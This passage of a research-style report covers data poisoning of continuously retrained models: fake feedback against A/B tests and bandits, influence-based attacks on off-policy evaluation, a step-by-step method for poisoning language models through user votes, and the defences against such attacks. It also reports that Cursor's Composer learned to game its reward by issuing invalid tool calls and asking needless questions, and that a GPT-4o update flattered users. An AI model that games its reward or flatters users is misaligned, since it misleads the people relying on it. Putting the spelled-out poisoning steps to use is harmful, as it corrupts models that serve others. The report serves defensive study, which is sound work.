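We can estimate the effect of this restriction using the success rates from the A/B example. Suppose an outsider supplies a constant share of the sessions that reach each model and always knows which one answered.

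| Share of fake sessions | Champion's apparent success rate | Challenger's apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 3% | 48.5% | 49.6% |

The outsider again needs about 2% of the traffic to reverse the order. At 3%, a bandit would eventually send nearly everyone to the worse model. On a site with a million sessions a day, 3% is 30,000 fake sessions a day for as long as the attack continues. The number of fake sessions needed grows in proportion to traffic, not with its logarithm. An outsider could save effort by concentrating on the first days of a comparison, when each model's average depends on few sessions, but neither paper tested that under this restriction.

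### Bandit algorithms that resist manipulation

Researchers have also designed bandit algorithms that tolerate some false rewards. Jun and colleagues mention one by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) that makes its choices partly at random. Its guarantee applies when the attacker must decide how to change every option's reward before learning which option the algorithm will choose. Zeng and colleagues note that most work on robust bandits makes this kind of assumption.

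Whether the guarantee holds for an outsider probably depends on whether they can tell the models apart. If they can't, they have to give feedback without knowing which model it will affect, much like the attacker in the robust-bandit papers. An outsider who recognises the models can choose the feedback after seeing which one answered, and the guarantee may no longer apply.

Another defence is to keep collecting genuine feedback on every option. Zeng and colleagues show that if this feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake records at a steady rate too, so the attack loses its main advantage. They compare this with a defence by Zuo that always gives up some reward, even when there is no attack. If the shop had a million sessions a day and always sent 5% of them to a model whose success rate was two percentage points lower, it would lose about 1,000 successes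 a day. That may be acceptable for a test that lasts a week or two.

### Off-policy evaluation and influential records

A bank may not want an untested fraud model to decide on real transfers, even for a few customers. Off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means a decision rule, avoids this by reusing the champion's past decisions.

One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one:

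weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the champion randomly approves 10% of transfers of a certain type, and the challenger would approve all of them. Each approved transfer of this type gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, because it represents ten that the challenger would have approved. One fake success among them therefore counts as much as ten successes with a weight of 1. If a case involves three such decisions in a row, the weights multiply to 1,000.

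Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied how much an attacker could distort such estimates by slightly altering the log. The best attack is hard to find directly. Even with only 1,000 records, there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 of them. The researchers use influence functions instead, which estimate how much the final result would change if one record changed slightly:

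change in estimated value ≈ sum over altered records of (influence × change to the record)

The attack then has four steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every record on the estimated value of the new policy.
2. Select the records with the greatest influence, for example the top 5%.
3. Shift each one in the direction that moves the estimate most, up to a fixed limit.
4. Try different step sizes and keep the largest that moves the estimate the right way.

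The researchers tested it on five simulated problems: treating cancer, treating HIV, driving a car up a hill, balancing a pole and crossing a grid. They altered only the descriptions of the situation in the records, such as a patient's condition, not the decisions or rewards. In the results below, the attacker altered 5% of the HIV records by up to 0.5 standard deviations of the distances between records. The columns differ in how often the old policy acted at random.

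| Evaluation method | Error, 5% random actions | Error, 25% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 334% | 427% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 118% | 1,489% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Consistent per-decision importance sampling | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.006% | 0% |

Bellman residual minimisation fits a model of each decision's long-term value, and the doubly robust method combines such a model with importance weights. The attack on the HIV problem aimed to lower the estimate, so an error of 334% would turn a value of 100 into −234. The last two methods in the table divide by the sum of the weights, which may stop any one record from dominating the estimate.

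No method was safe on every problem. Weighted importance sampling, the most accurate method in the table, had an error of 100% on the hill-driving problem. That figure comes from a summary of all five problems, and it is unclear what share of the records was altered. The summary lists the share as 1.0, which would mean every record by the paper's definition, but the main text describes attacks on 3% to 5% of records.

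#### Did the attack change which policy won?

The experiments do not show whether the attack would change a promotion decision. The researchers evaluated one policy per problem, so there was no ranking for the attack to reverse. A large error matters less if it affects both candidates equally. Suppose the challenger's true value is 100 and the champion's is 90. If poisoning lowers both estimates by 20%, the challenger still wins by 80 to 72. If it lowers the challenger's estimate by 20% and the champion's by 5%, the champion wins by 85.5 to 80.

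Unequal errors seem likely in practice because only the challenger's value depends on the vulnerable calculation. An operator can measure the champion's value directly from its own logs, without weights or a model of what might have happened.

The attacker in these experiments is much stronger than an outsider such as a bank's customer, who can add records to the log but can't read or edit it. Lobo and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the whole log, knows the new policy and the evaluation method, and can change other people's records. They justify the assumptions about what the attacker knows only for medicine, where researchers often publish models for others to check.

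Two of the comparisons suggest how a weaker attacker would do. When the researchers picked records at random but shifted them in the most harmful direction, the attack was usually weaker, though it did almost as well on the cancer and HIV problems. When they also chose the direction at random, the attack had hardly any effect. An outsider might therefore not need to pick the most influential records, but would need to know which changes do harm.

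#### Finding the altered records

The researchers also tried to find the altered records with two standard tools for detecting unusual data. Isolation forest looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, and local outlier factor looks for points in sparse regions. The table shows what each tool flagged after the attack on the doubly robust method.

| Problem | Isolation forest: altered / clean records flagged | Local outlier factor: altered / clean records flagged |
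|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100% / 26% | 2% / 5% |
| HIV | 47% / 16% | 8% / 7% |
| Grid | 100% / 90% | 1% / 7% |

Local outlier factor was nearly useless. Isolation forest found every altered record in the cancer data but also flagged a quarter of the clean ones. With 5% of the records altered, only about one in six flagged records would be poisoned. An operator who deleted everything flagged would lose much of the rare data that off-policy evaluation depends on.

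Many operators would use off-policy evaluation only to decide which challengers to test live. A bad challenger with an inflated estimate could still fail the A/B test. But a good challenger whose estimate the attacker has lowered would never reach users, so the operator would have no live results from which to notice the mistake.

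## Language models retrained on user feedback

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect votes, accepted suggestions and complaints, the kind of feedback used to decide A/B tests. Some also train models on this feedback, so a user who gives misleading feedback may influence both what the next model learns and whether the company deploys it.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company blog post from March 2026, describe how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The loop runs as follows:

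1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and records how users respond to it.
2. Software converts these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens (words or parts of words), into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new checkpoint against several evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
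5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still said the company shipped an improved checkpoint several times a day.

Step 4 is a promotion gate. If Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, small losses could add up, as at the hypothetical bank. Ten promotions would take about two days, though, instead of ten weeks.

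Cursor also ran an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

It does not give the reward formula either. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output, but he would not discuss the reward signal used to train Composer 2. This secrecy makes an attack harder, although an attacker could guess from the measures in the A/B test which reactions matter.

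Cursor has been more open about an earlier loop for Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

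The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. If honest users accept a certain insecure suggestion 20% of the time, the model would learn to stop showing it. An attacker who always accepts it can raise the average to 25% by supplying 6.25% of the responses. If honest users see the suggestion 1,000 times a day, the attacker needs about 67 false acceptances a day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but an attacker targeting a rarely used software library would compete only with that library's users. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and nobody has tested this attack on it.

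### Two faults in Composer's reward

During training, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model fails at a certain kind of task 80% of the time, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. An invalid call avoids that penalty because the example is left out of training. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

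The second fault was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing code. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor caught the problem through monitoring, not the evaluation suites. It then changed the reward.

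Both were faults in Cursor's own reward that the model exploited during training. No outsider caused them, and the post reports no poisoning.

### How one user can poison a model with votes

An outsider faces an obstacle that the poisoners of spam filters did not. A spammer writes the emails that the filter learns from, but a chatbot's user can vote only on what the model wrote. In 2025, researchers showed that a user can get around this by telling the model what to write:

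1. The attacker sends a prompt that asks the model to toss a coin and give one of two answers, depending on the result. One answer contains a false claim and the other is harmless.
2. The model gives one of the two. In tests of two small models, Qwen gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%.
3. The attacker votes for the false answer or against the harmless one, and repeats the process.
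4. The company trains its next model on the votes, along with everyone else's.

Because of the coin toss, the model can give either answer. If it always gave the false answer to this prompt, a vote for that answer could hardly make it more likely. The attack works if the learned preference for the false answer carries over to ordinary questions that don't mention a coin.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). This method learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The main tests used 2,000 pieces of feedback, with 200 from the attack and the rest from a public dataset of rated answers rather than a live service.

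One false claim was that a "Wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Others were invented financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The table shows how often the model chose the false statement when it had to pick between two answers.

| False claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the question added to the coin-toss prompt | 5% | 65% |
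| Financial news | 34% | 81% |

In a third test, the attacker rewarded code that connects to a financial website without checking the site's security certificate, which would let someone intercept the data. When the trained model chose between two answers, it picked the insecure one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But when it wrote programs itself, 60% of them contained the flaw.

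Scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, hardly changed. They stayed around 60% after the false-animal attack and around 70% after the insecure-code attack, and rose by two percentage points after the financial-news attack.

#### Choosing a false answer and writing one

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the false claims about animals and finance almost disappeared. The model went back to its earlier answers even when the attack supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 pieces of feedback. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it wrote the false claim 16% of the time.

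The researchers suspect that enough poisoned data would close the gap, but one preliminary result is weak evidence for that. They also suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it a fact that contradicts its knowledge. Insecure code is common in public software, which may be why 200 examples were enough.

They repeated the false-animal test with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, and describe the effect as comparable to KTO's. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase, but either way the multiple-choice effect was much weaker than with KTO.

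*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in two other small models. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make the models criticise AI whenever the topic came up. The models learned the preference, but their written answers only partly reflected it. One possible explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards the difference in likelihood between two answers, not the likelihood of the preferred one alone.

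For example, a model might give a poisoned answer once in 10,000 responses and an ordinary answer once in 100. If training makes the ordinary answer a thousand times rarer, the poisoned answer becomes ten times as likely as the ordinary one. But it still appears only once in 10,000 responses, because other answers replace the ordinary one.

### From a small experiment to a large service

The voting experiment supports only the conclusion that a few hundred votes can change a small model's preferences without lowering its general test scores. Composer has 1.04 trillion parameters according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about 150 times as many as Zephyr, and Cursor uses a different training method. Nobody has published a test of the attack on a live service.

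#### Many users

One person's votes may influence a model even on a large service. The researchers found that success in the financial-news test depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that this happens because the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

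If that result held at any scale, 100 votes would be enough against a company that trains on a million, but they would make up only 0.01% of the data, and the smallest share in that test was 1%.

Companies may also train on only part of their feedback. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta uses only a selection of daily traffic to train the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, because there is too much to use in full. Suppose a company receives a million votes between updates and trains on 10,000 chosen at random. To get 100 poisoned votes into the training set, an attacker would have to cast about 10,000. If the company also counted no more than five votes per account, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts. Spammers have used large numbers of hijacked accounts to cast false "not spam" votes, so an attack on this scale is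 possible, but it would take far more than one user's account.

#### Filters

Meta's selection process removes prompts that are very similar to one another and limits each AI character to 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues introduced these rules to keep the data varied, not to stop attackers. The rules would probably still remove many copies of a coin-toss prompt, unless the attacker reworded each one. An attacker could also spread the prompts over many characters to stay under the 3% limit.

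A company could also ignore votes on answers that the user dictated. In the attacks with false facts, the prompt contains the false sentence word for word, so software could detect the overlap between prompt and answer. The filter would also discard votes on harmless requests, such as those to correct a user's own text. It would work less well against the insecure-code attack, where the prompt specifies one setting and the model writes the rest of the program.

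Cursor's loop learns from what users do with the code, so it doesn't need votes. An attacker might ask Composer to use an insecure setting half the time, keep those edits and complain about the others. Whether this would work depends on how Cursor calculates rewards and whether it filters suspicious accounts. The post doesn't explain either.

#### The promotion gate

A gate that relies on general benchmarks would probably pass the poisoned models, since their TinyMMLU scores hardly changed. An A/B test would not help much either, because few users would ask about the false claim during the test.

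More specific tests could catch some of the attacks. A gate that scanned generated programs for disabled security checks should detect a flaw in 60% of the relevant ones. A false fact is harder to find because, as with MetaPoison, the company does not know what to test.

Later training might remove the poison. The researchers call the change persistent because it outlasts the attacker's conversation. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "persistent" for a stricter property, which includes surviving further training on clean data. The voting experiment did not test for this, because it measured the models after one round of training. In a loop like Cursor's, the next update comes about five hours later and might weaken the effect, or strengthen it if the attacker keeps sending feedback.

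### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Honest votes can also produce a model that the company regrets releasing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

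OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a detailed account of the update. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

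A made-up example shows how a new reward can reverse a model's preference without changing the old one:

| | Main reward | User votes | Total if votes count 0.2 | Total if votes count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

The flattering answer wins once the votes have a weight above 0.6. False votes could make it win at a lower weight by raising its score.

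OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other measures, so a model trained to win votes is likely to do well in them whether or not its answers are better. False votes would therefore help an attacker twice, first in training the challenger and then in comparing it with the champion.

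OpenAI's account is good evidence that a new feedback signal can contribute to a harmful change that passes both offline tests and an A/B test. However, it does not separate the effect of users' votes from that of the other changes. It also does not mention manipulation, and nothing suggests that the votes were false.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain models before release and comment on them directly. Human testers could notice a general change in tone but would be unlikely to find a false claim about one obscure subject.

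### Defences for user feedback

The most direct defence is to give raw user feedback less influence. Meta trains its chat model mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, who compare answers and rewrite poor ones. Models that predict users' reactions play a smaller part, because Nie and colleagues found the reactions noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta kept only two of these predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

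Meta's models still improved on the measures the company chose. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased user engagement. The study did not test the system against an attacker. An outsider could supply conversations for the annotators to judge, but could not choose the labels.

Another approach, which takes less work, is to check a small part of the feedback. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model, which scores answers during training, on noisy feedback and a few clean labels. In the paper's examples, language models trained with it refused harmful requests hidden in role-playing prompts, while those trained with other reward models did not. These results concern noise, though, and an attacker's votes are not random. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback; 2026) points out that work on noisy preferences usually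 leaves out an attacker who strategically chooses which comparisons to corrupt. It also notes that such an attack is made harder because changing a preference affects the final model less directly and less predictably than changing a numerical reward.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) limits the influence of any one person. It uses each person's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of an answer, then takes the median across people for each feature. As in ANTIDOTE, the median stops one extreme value from dominating the result.

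On a public service, most users vote too rarely for the method to estimate reliably what they value, and an attacker with enough accounts can move the median. A handful of accounts might be enough on an obscure subject, where few honest people vote.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no votes. The model answers each prompt several times, and a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking a solution. According to the paper, this method is essentially immune to poisoned preferences if the company controls the whole training process, because no outside preferences enter it. A coding company could use software tests as the rule, but these would not show whether a programmer found an explanation clear or wanted the edit at all. Cursor adopted its live loop because simulated training environments reproduce users poorly.

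## Defences that cover the whole retraining pipeline

ANTIDOTE protects one kind of detector, RONI screens emails before training, and a trusted holdout set tests the finished challenger. An attacker blocked by one of these defences may try another stage of the pipeline. Security guides therefore recommend checks from data collection to recovery after an attack, but few of these checks have been tested against an attacker who knows about them.

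### Limiting and tracing the training data

An operator can limit how much training data any one user or internet address supplies. Bursztein suggests either capping the number of examples from each user or giving them less weight as the user submits more. The table shows the combined weight of 1,000 false reports if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on.

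| Accounts | Reports per account | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The limit stops an attacker with one account but not one with a thousand. Bursztein observed that a related defence, limiting how often people could test a filter, helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses. Weighting also reduces the influence of honest users who report a lot of spam. His post gives no measurements of how well weighting works. At the hypothetical bank, a limit per account would do little against a thief who uses a victim's account, because the frauds and the victim's own payments come from the same account.

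Provenance records, which show where data came from, protect against a different attacker. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security framework that requires a signed record of the data, settings and computers used to train each model. Under this framework, a data scientist and a security engineer must both approve every new version.

Some systems use hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to reveal later changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes a system that combines the hashes of the data, code, settings and model into one code and stores it on a shared ledger. If anyone changes one of the files, a newly computed code won't match the stored one.

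A hash could expose an employee who altered the bank's log, but not the thief, whose transfers enter the log as genuine records. Provenance records help against an outsider mainly after the attack, when the bank knows which accounts the thief used and has to find every model trained on data from them.

The main drawback is the work of adding such records to an existing pipeline. Nirujan and colleagues find that developers resist tools that require restructuring a pipeline. They also cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects, which used simple experiment-tracking tools far more often than tools for managing workflows or monitoring drift.

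### Waiting before using new data

Waiting before training on new data gives the bank time to correct the labels. Suppose the champion accepts 100 frauds, and each week customers report half of those still undiscovered. After one week, 50 frauds are still labelled "legitimate", and after four weeks about six are. But a bank that waits four weeks trains its challenger on data that is a month old.

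Waiting does not help against transfers between the thief's own accounts, because those transfers are labelled correctly from the start. An attacker who knows the delay can also still time an attack to the retraining schedule by starting earlier. Both points are inferences from how labels reach the bank, not experimental results.

Bursztein recommends another kind of delay, in which the operator gives users as little feedback as possible and gives it late. This is meant to slow down attackers who test messages against a filter, but it would also make it harder for attackers to learn whether poisoning had worked. A bank can't withhold feedback as easily, because customers soon notice a blocked payment.

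### The golden dataset and the dark launch

Bursztein recommends launching a new classifier only if it accurately classifies a "golden dataset", a test set of known attacks and normal content chosen by staff. A random sample of 10,000 transfers contains only about ten frauds, but the bank could select 50 examples of each of 20 known types. A challenger that had learned to accept one type would get all 50 examples of it wrong. The set cannot include a type of fraud the bank has never seen, so an attacker who knows this would choose a new type.

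Zhang and colleagues also use a golden dataset to screen training data, and say it should be at least 10% as large as the training data. The hypothetical bank handles seven million transfers a week, so it would need 700,000 verified transfers to screen one week of data. An investigator who checked 100 a day would need 7,000 working days.

A dark launch runs the challenger in the background on live traffic and can cover far more cases without anyone checking labels. Bursztein lists A/B testing and backtesting, which uses stored traffic, as alternatives.

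A dark launch might catch the poisoned challenger that passed the bank's one-point margin. That model failed on one type of transfer, which occurred about 1,000 times a day. If it also disagreed with the champion on 2% of other transfers, as an unpoisoned challenger might, the bank would see about 21,000 disagreements a day. An unpoisoned challenger would produce about 20,000, so the total might not seem unusual. But if the bank grouped the results by type of transfer, it would find 100% disagreement in one group and 2% in the others.

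Staff would still have to decide whether the challenger was poisoned or had learned something useful, and the bank would have to pay to run both models. An attacker who had planted a backdoor could avoid detection by waiting until the dark launch ended to use the trigger pattern. Bursztein does not report testing the golden dataset or the dark launch against such an attacker.

### Staged release and rollback

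In a staged release, the challenger first handles a small share of live traffic and gets more if it performs well. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a paper about automated software releases, gives an example rule that blocks promotion if the new version's error rate exceeds the old version's by more than 2%.

If the poisoned challenger handled 1% of the bank's traffic for a day, it would make about ten extra errors instead of 1,000. Ten extra errors in 10,000 transfers raise the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, so the release would continue if the rule allows an increase of two percentage points. If the rule allows an increase of 2% of the champion's 3% error rate, seven extra errors would block the release, but chance alone would often cause that many.

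The method is better at limiting the damage from a sudden, general failure than at finding a narrow weakness. An attacker who knows about it can wait for the full release before exploiting such a weakness. Until then, a good challenger helps only a small share of customers.

If a poisoned model gets through, the operator has to restore the training data as well as the model. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends keeping old versions of both. At the hypothetical bank, a full recovery could work like this:

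1. The bank pauses retraining and returns to the last champion it trusts.
2. Staff use the provenance records to find out when the suspicious data arrived and which models trained on it.
3. They restore the data from before that date and add later data that they have checked.
4. They train a new challenger from scratch, or from a model older than the poison, and test it before promotion.

Storage would be a small expense. At one kilobyte per transfer, the bank would store about 365 gigabytes a year. Losing recent unpoisoned data matters more, because the restored model may not recognise new kinds of fraud.

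An attacker who knows how long the bank keeps old versions can spread the poisoning over a longer period. If a Boiling Frog attack began 12 weeks ago and the bank keeps eight weeks of versions, none of the saved versions is clean. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing a "safe mode" model that puts security ahead of performance. Bursztein advises operators to rehearse their response and make sure they can halt processing while they investigate. None of these sources tests recovery from a slow attack.

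### The mathematics of poisoning a stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treat poisoning as an optimisation problem. A model learns from T examples in order, and the attacker may alter at most K of them. Every altered example must stay within a permitted range. Let w_t be the model after t updates and f(w_t) the harm it does. The attacker has one of two goals:

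- In the semi-online setting, maximise f(w_T), the harm done by the final model.
- In the fully online setting, maximise f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T), the total harm done by all versions.

The semi-online goal suits an attack on a bank that releases only the model it has at the end of each week, while the fully online goal suits one on a system that deploys every update.

The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, along with the training method and any defence. An altered example's position in the stream matters because the example affects every later update. In the experiments, attacks that considered the order of examples were significantly more powerful than those that ignored it.

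Models whose updates shrank quickly over time were more vulnerable. This seems to conflict with Kloft and Laskov's finding that a detector is safer if each new point counts for less. The results probably differ because Kloft and Laskov's detector started with clean data, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the earliest examples, and small later updates do little to repair that damage.

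### When a filter can stop the attack

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines four filters that accept or reject each example before the model learns from it. Unlike most of the checks above, these filters were evaluated against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. In the main analysis, the attacker also knows the clean data stream, can add examples anywhere in it and wants to move the model to a chosen target.

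The model is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. Each accepted example changes the weights by

change = step size × label × features × c

The label is +1 or −1, and c is between 0 and 1 and larger when the model fits the example badly. A filter can therefore stop an attack by accepting only examples that push the weights away from the attacker's target.

Suppose a bank's model has one feature, which averages +2 for legitimate transfers (label +1) and −2 for frauds (label −1). The model starts with a positive weight, and the attacker wants to make it negative. If a filter accepts only transfers within 1 of their class average, every accepted transfer labelled legitimate has a value between 1 and 3, and every one labelled fraud has a value between −3 and −1. The label times the feature is positive for all of them, so no number of accepted examples can make the weight negative.

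If the filter allows a distance of 2.5, the attacker can add legitimate transfers with a value of −0.4. Each one lowers the weight, and enough of them make it negative.

The table gives the conditions for all four filters. The origin is the point where every feature is zero.

| Filter | Allows rapid poisoning | Makes the target unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit: rejects examples whose features are too large overall | Always | Never |
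| Labelling oracle: an annotator chooses the label | If even very small examples can push towards the target | If all permitted pushes lie in a convex region that contains no point in the target's direction |
| Distance to centre: rejects examples far from their class average | If the permitted area includes the origin | If the limit is tight and the class averages push away from the target |
| Slab: measures distance only along the line between the two class averages | If the permitted area includes the origin | If the limit is tight and the class averages push away from the target |

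Poisoning is rapid if the number of examples needed grows only with log(λ/ε), where λ is the length of the target's weight vector and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the target. Each halving of ε then takes a fixed number of extra examples. Tightening the length limit increases that number but also rejects more genuine examples.

The distance and slab filters need clean data to calculate the class averages. Their guarantee also covers only the chosen target, so an attacker might still reach another harmful model. Wang and colleagues leave backdoors and attacks on single inputs to future work.

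They tested all the filters except the labelling oracle on four datasets. The slab filter was the strongest, and by their calculations it could make the target unreachable while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples.

In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at fixed positions without knowing what would come next. The damage depended on how hard the task was to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented tasks in which a length limit is the only defence and the attacker adds one example for every ten clean ones. If there is one feature and the model can learn the whole rule from any clean example, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and the model can learn about only one from each clean example, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

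### How a strict filter slows adaptation

In the realistic test, the error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too much poison. But the clean data in these experiments did not drift. When data drifts, a strict filter, like RONI, may reject the examples the model needs most.

Suppose one feature of the bank's transfers follows a normal distribution, and the filter accepts values near the old average. Customers' habits then change, which moves the average by one or two standard deviations. The table shows how many of the new transfers the filter accepts and how large the change appears in the accepted data.

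| Old traffic accepted | True shift | New traffic accepted | Shift in accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 74% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 2 | 36% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 1 | 49% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 2 | 17% | 0.52 |

With the 70% filter, the model's training data would reflect only about a quarter of the larger shift. If the bank re-centred the filter each week on the data it had just accepted, the centre of the 90% filter would move about 1.8 of the two standard deviations in three weeks. But re-centring would also let a Boiling Frog attacker move the filter a little each week.

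The bank could instead have investigators check a random sample of rejected transfers and widen the filter only for changes they confirm. Even without drift, the 90% filter rejects 100,000 transfers a day. If those included all 200 of the thief's transfers, a sample of 500 would contain one of them on average. A genuine change affecting many customers would appear much more often. But the filter would adapt more slowly, because investigators need time to establish which transfers are fraudulent.

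### Checking successive updates against each other

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes a defence that checks for suspicious changes between updates rather than filtering individual examples. A large change in the model may mean that the new data is poisoned, or that clean data is repairing earlier damage. The defence computes a score by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If this score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates, because either one could contain the poison.

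The paper's guarantee for rare attacks takes the form of a bound. With K poisoned updates out of T, the expected squared error in the model's parameters is at most of the order of

K² / (εT)

where ε is the permitted probability of a false alarm at any point in the sequence. The proof covers attacks that stay just below the alarm threshold, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The model is a linear regression, and the correct relation between inputs and answers never changes.
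- The attacker alters only the answers in the training data, not the inputs.
- The number of poisoned updates stays fixed as training continues, although a stronger assumption about noise allows it to grow slowly.
- The data keeps providing information about every feature.

For a fixed number of attacks, the bound falls to a tenth of its value when the number of updates rises from 100 to 1,000. Those 900 additional updates would take about 17 years at one a week, or about six months at one every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, though Cursor's model is far from a linear regression.

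In the experiments, the researchers randomly chose ten of 100 updates to poison. The defence detected every attack on two image models, one linear and one non-linear. The linear model's accuracy stayed so stable under attack that an accuracy test alone might have missed the poisoning.

The defence must store three versions of the model as well as large matrices. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the exact form of the defence stores about 300 million numbers, although an approximation needs far fewer. Each false alarm also makes the system discard two updates. An attacker who wants to keep an old model in service might exploit this by poisoning every second update so obviously that the system keeps discarding both the poisoned update and the clean one paired with it.

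No method of the type studied in the paper can guarantee convergence if the attacker shifts the data in a constant share of updates, because such poisoning can look statistically the same as real change. An operator who expects frequent drift therefore needs outside evidence, such as investigators' findings, to tell poisoning from real change.

### What frameworks and rules require

Official and industry guidance combines many of these checks. AWS rates a lack of protection against poisoning as a high risk and tells customers to use only trusted data sources, monitor drift, compare new models with old ones and prepare for rollback. A bank that retrains a model on its customers' transfers cannot limit itself to trusted sources, so it depends more on monitoring, comparison and rollback.

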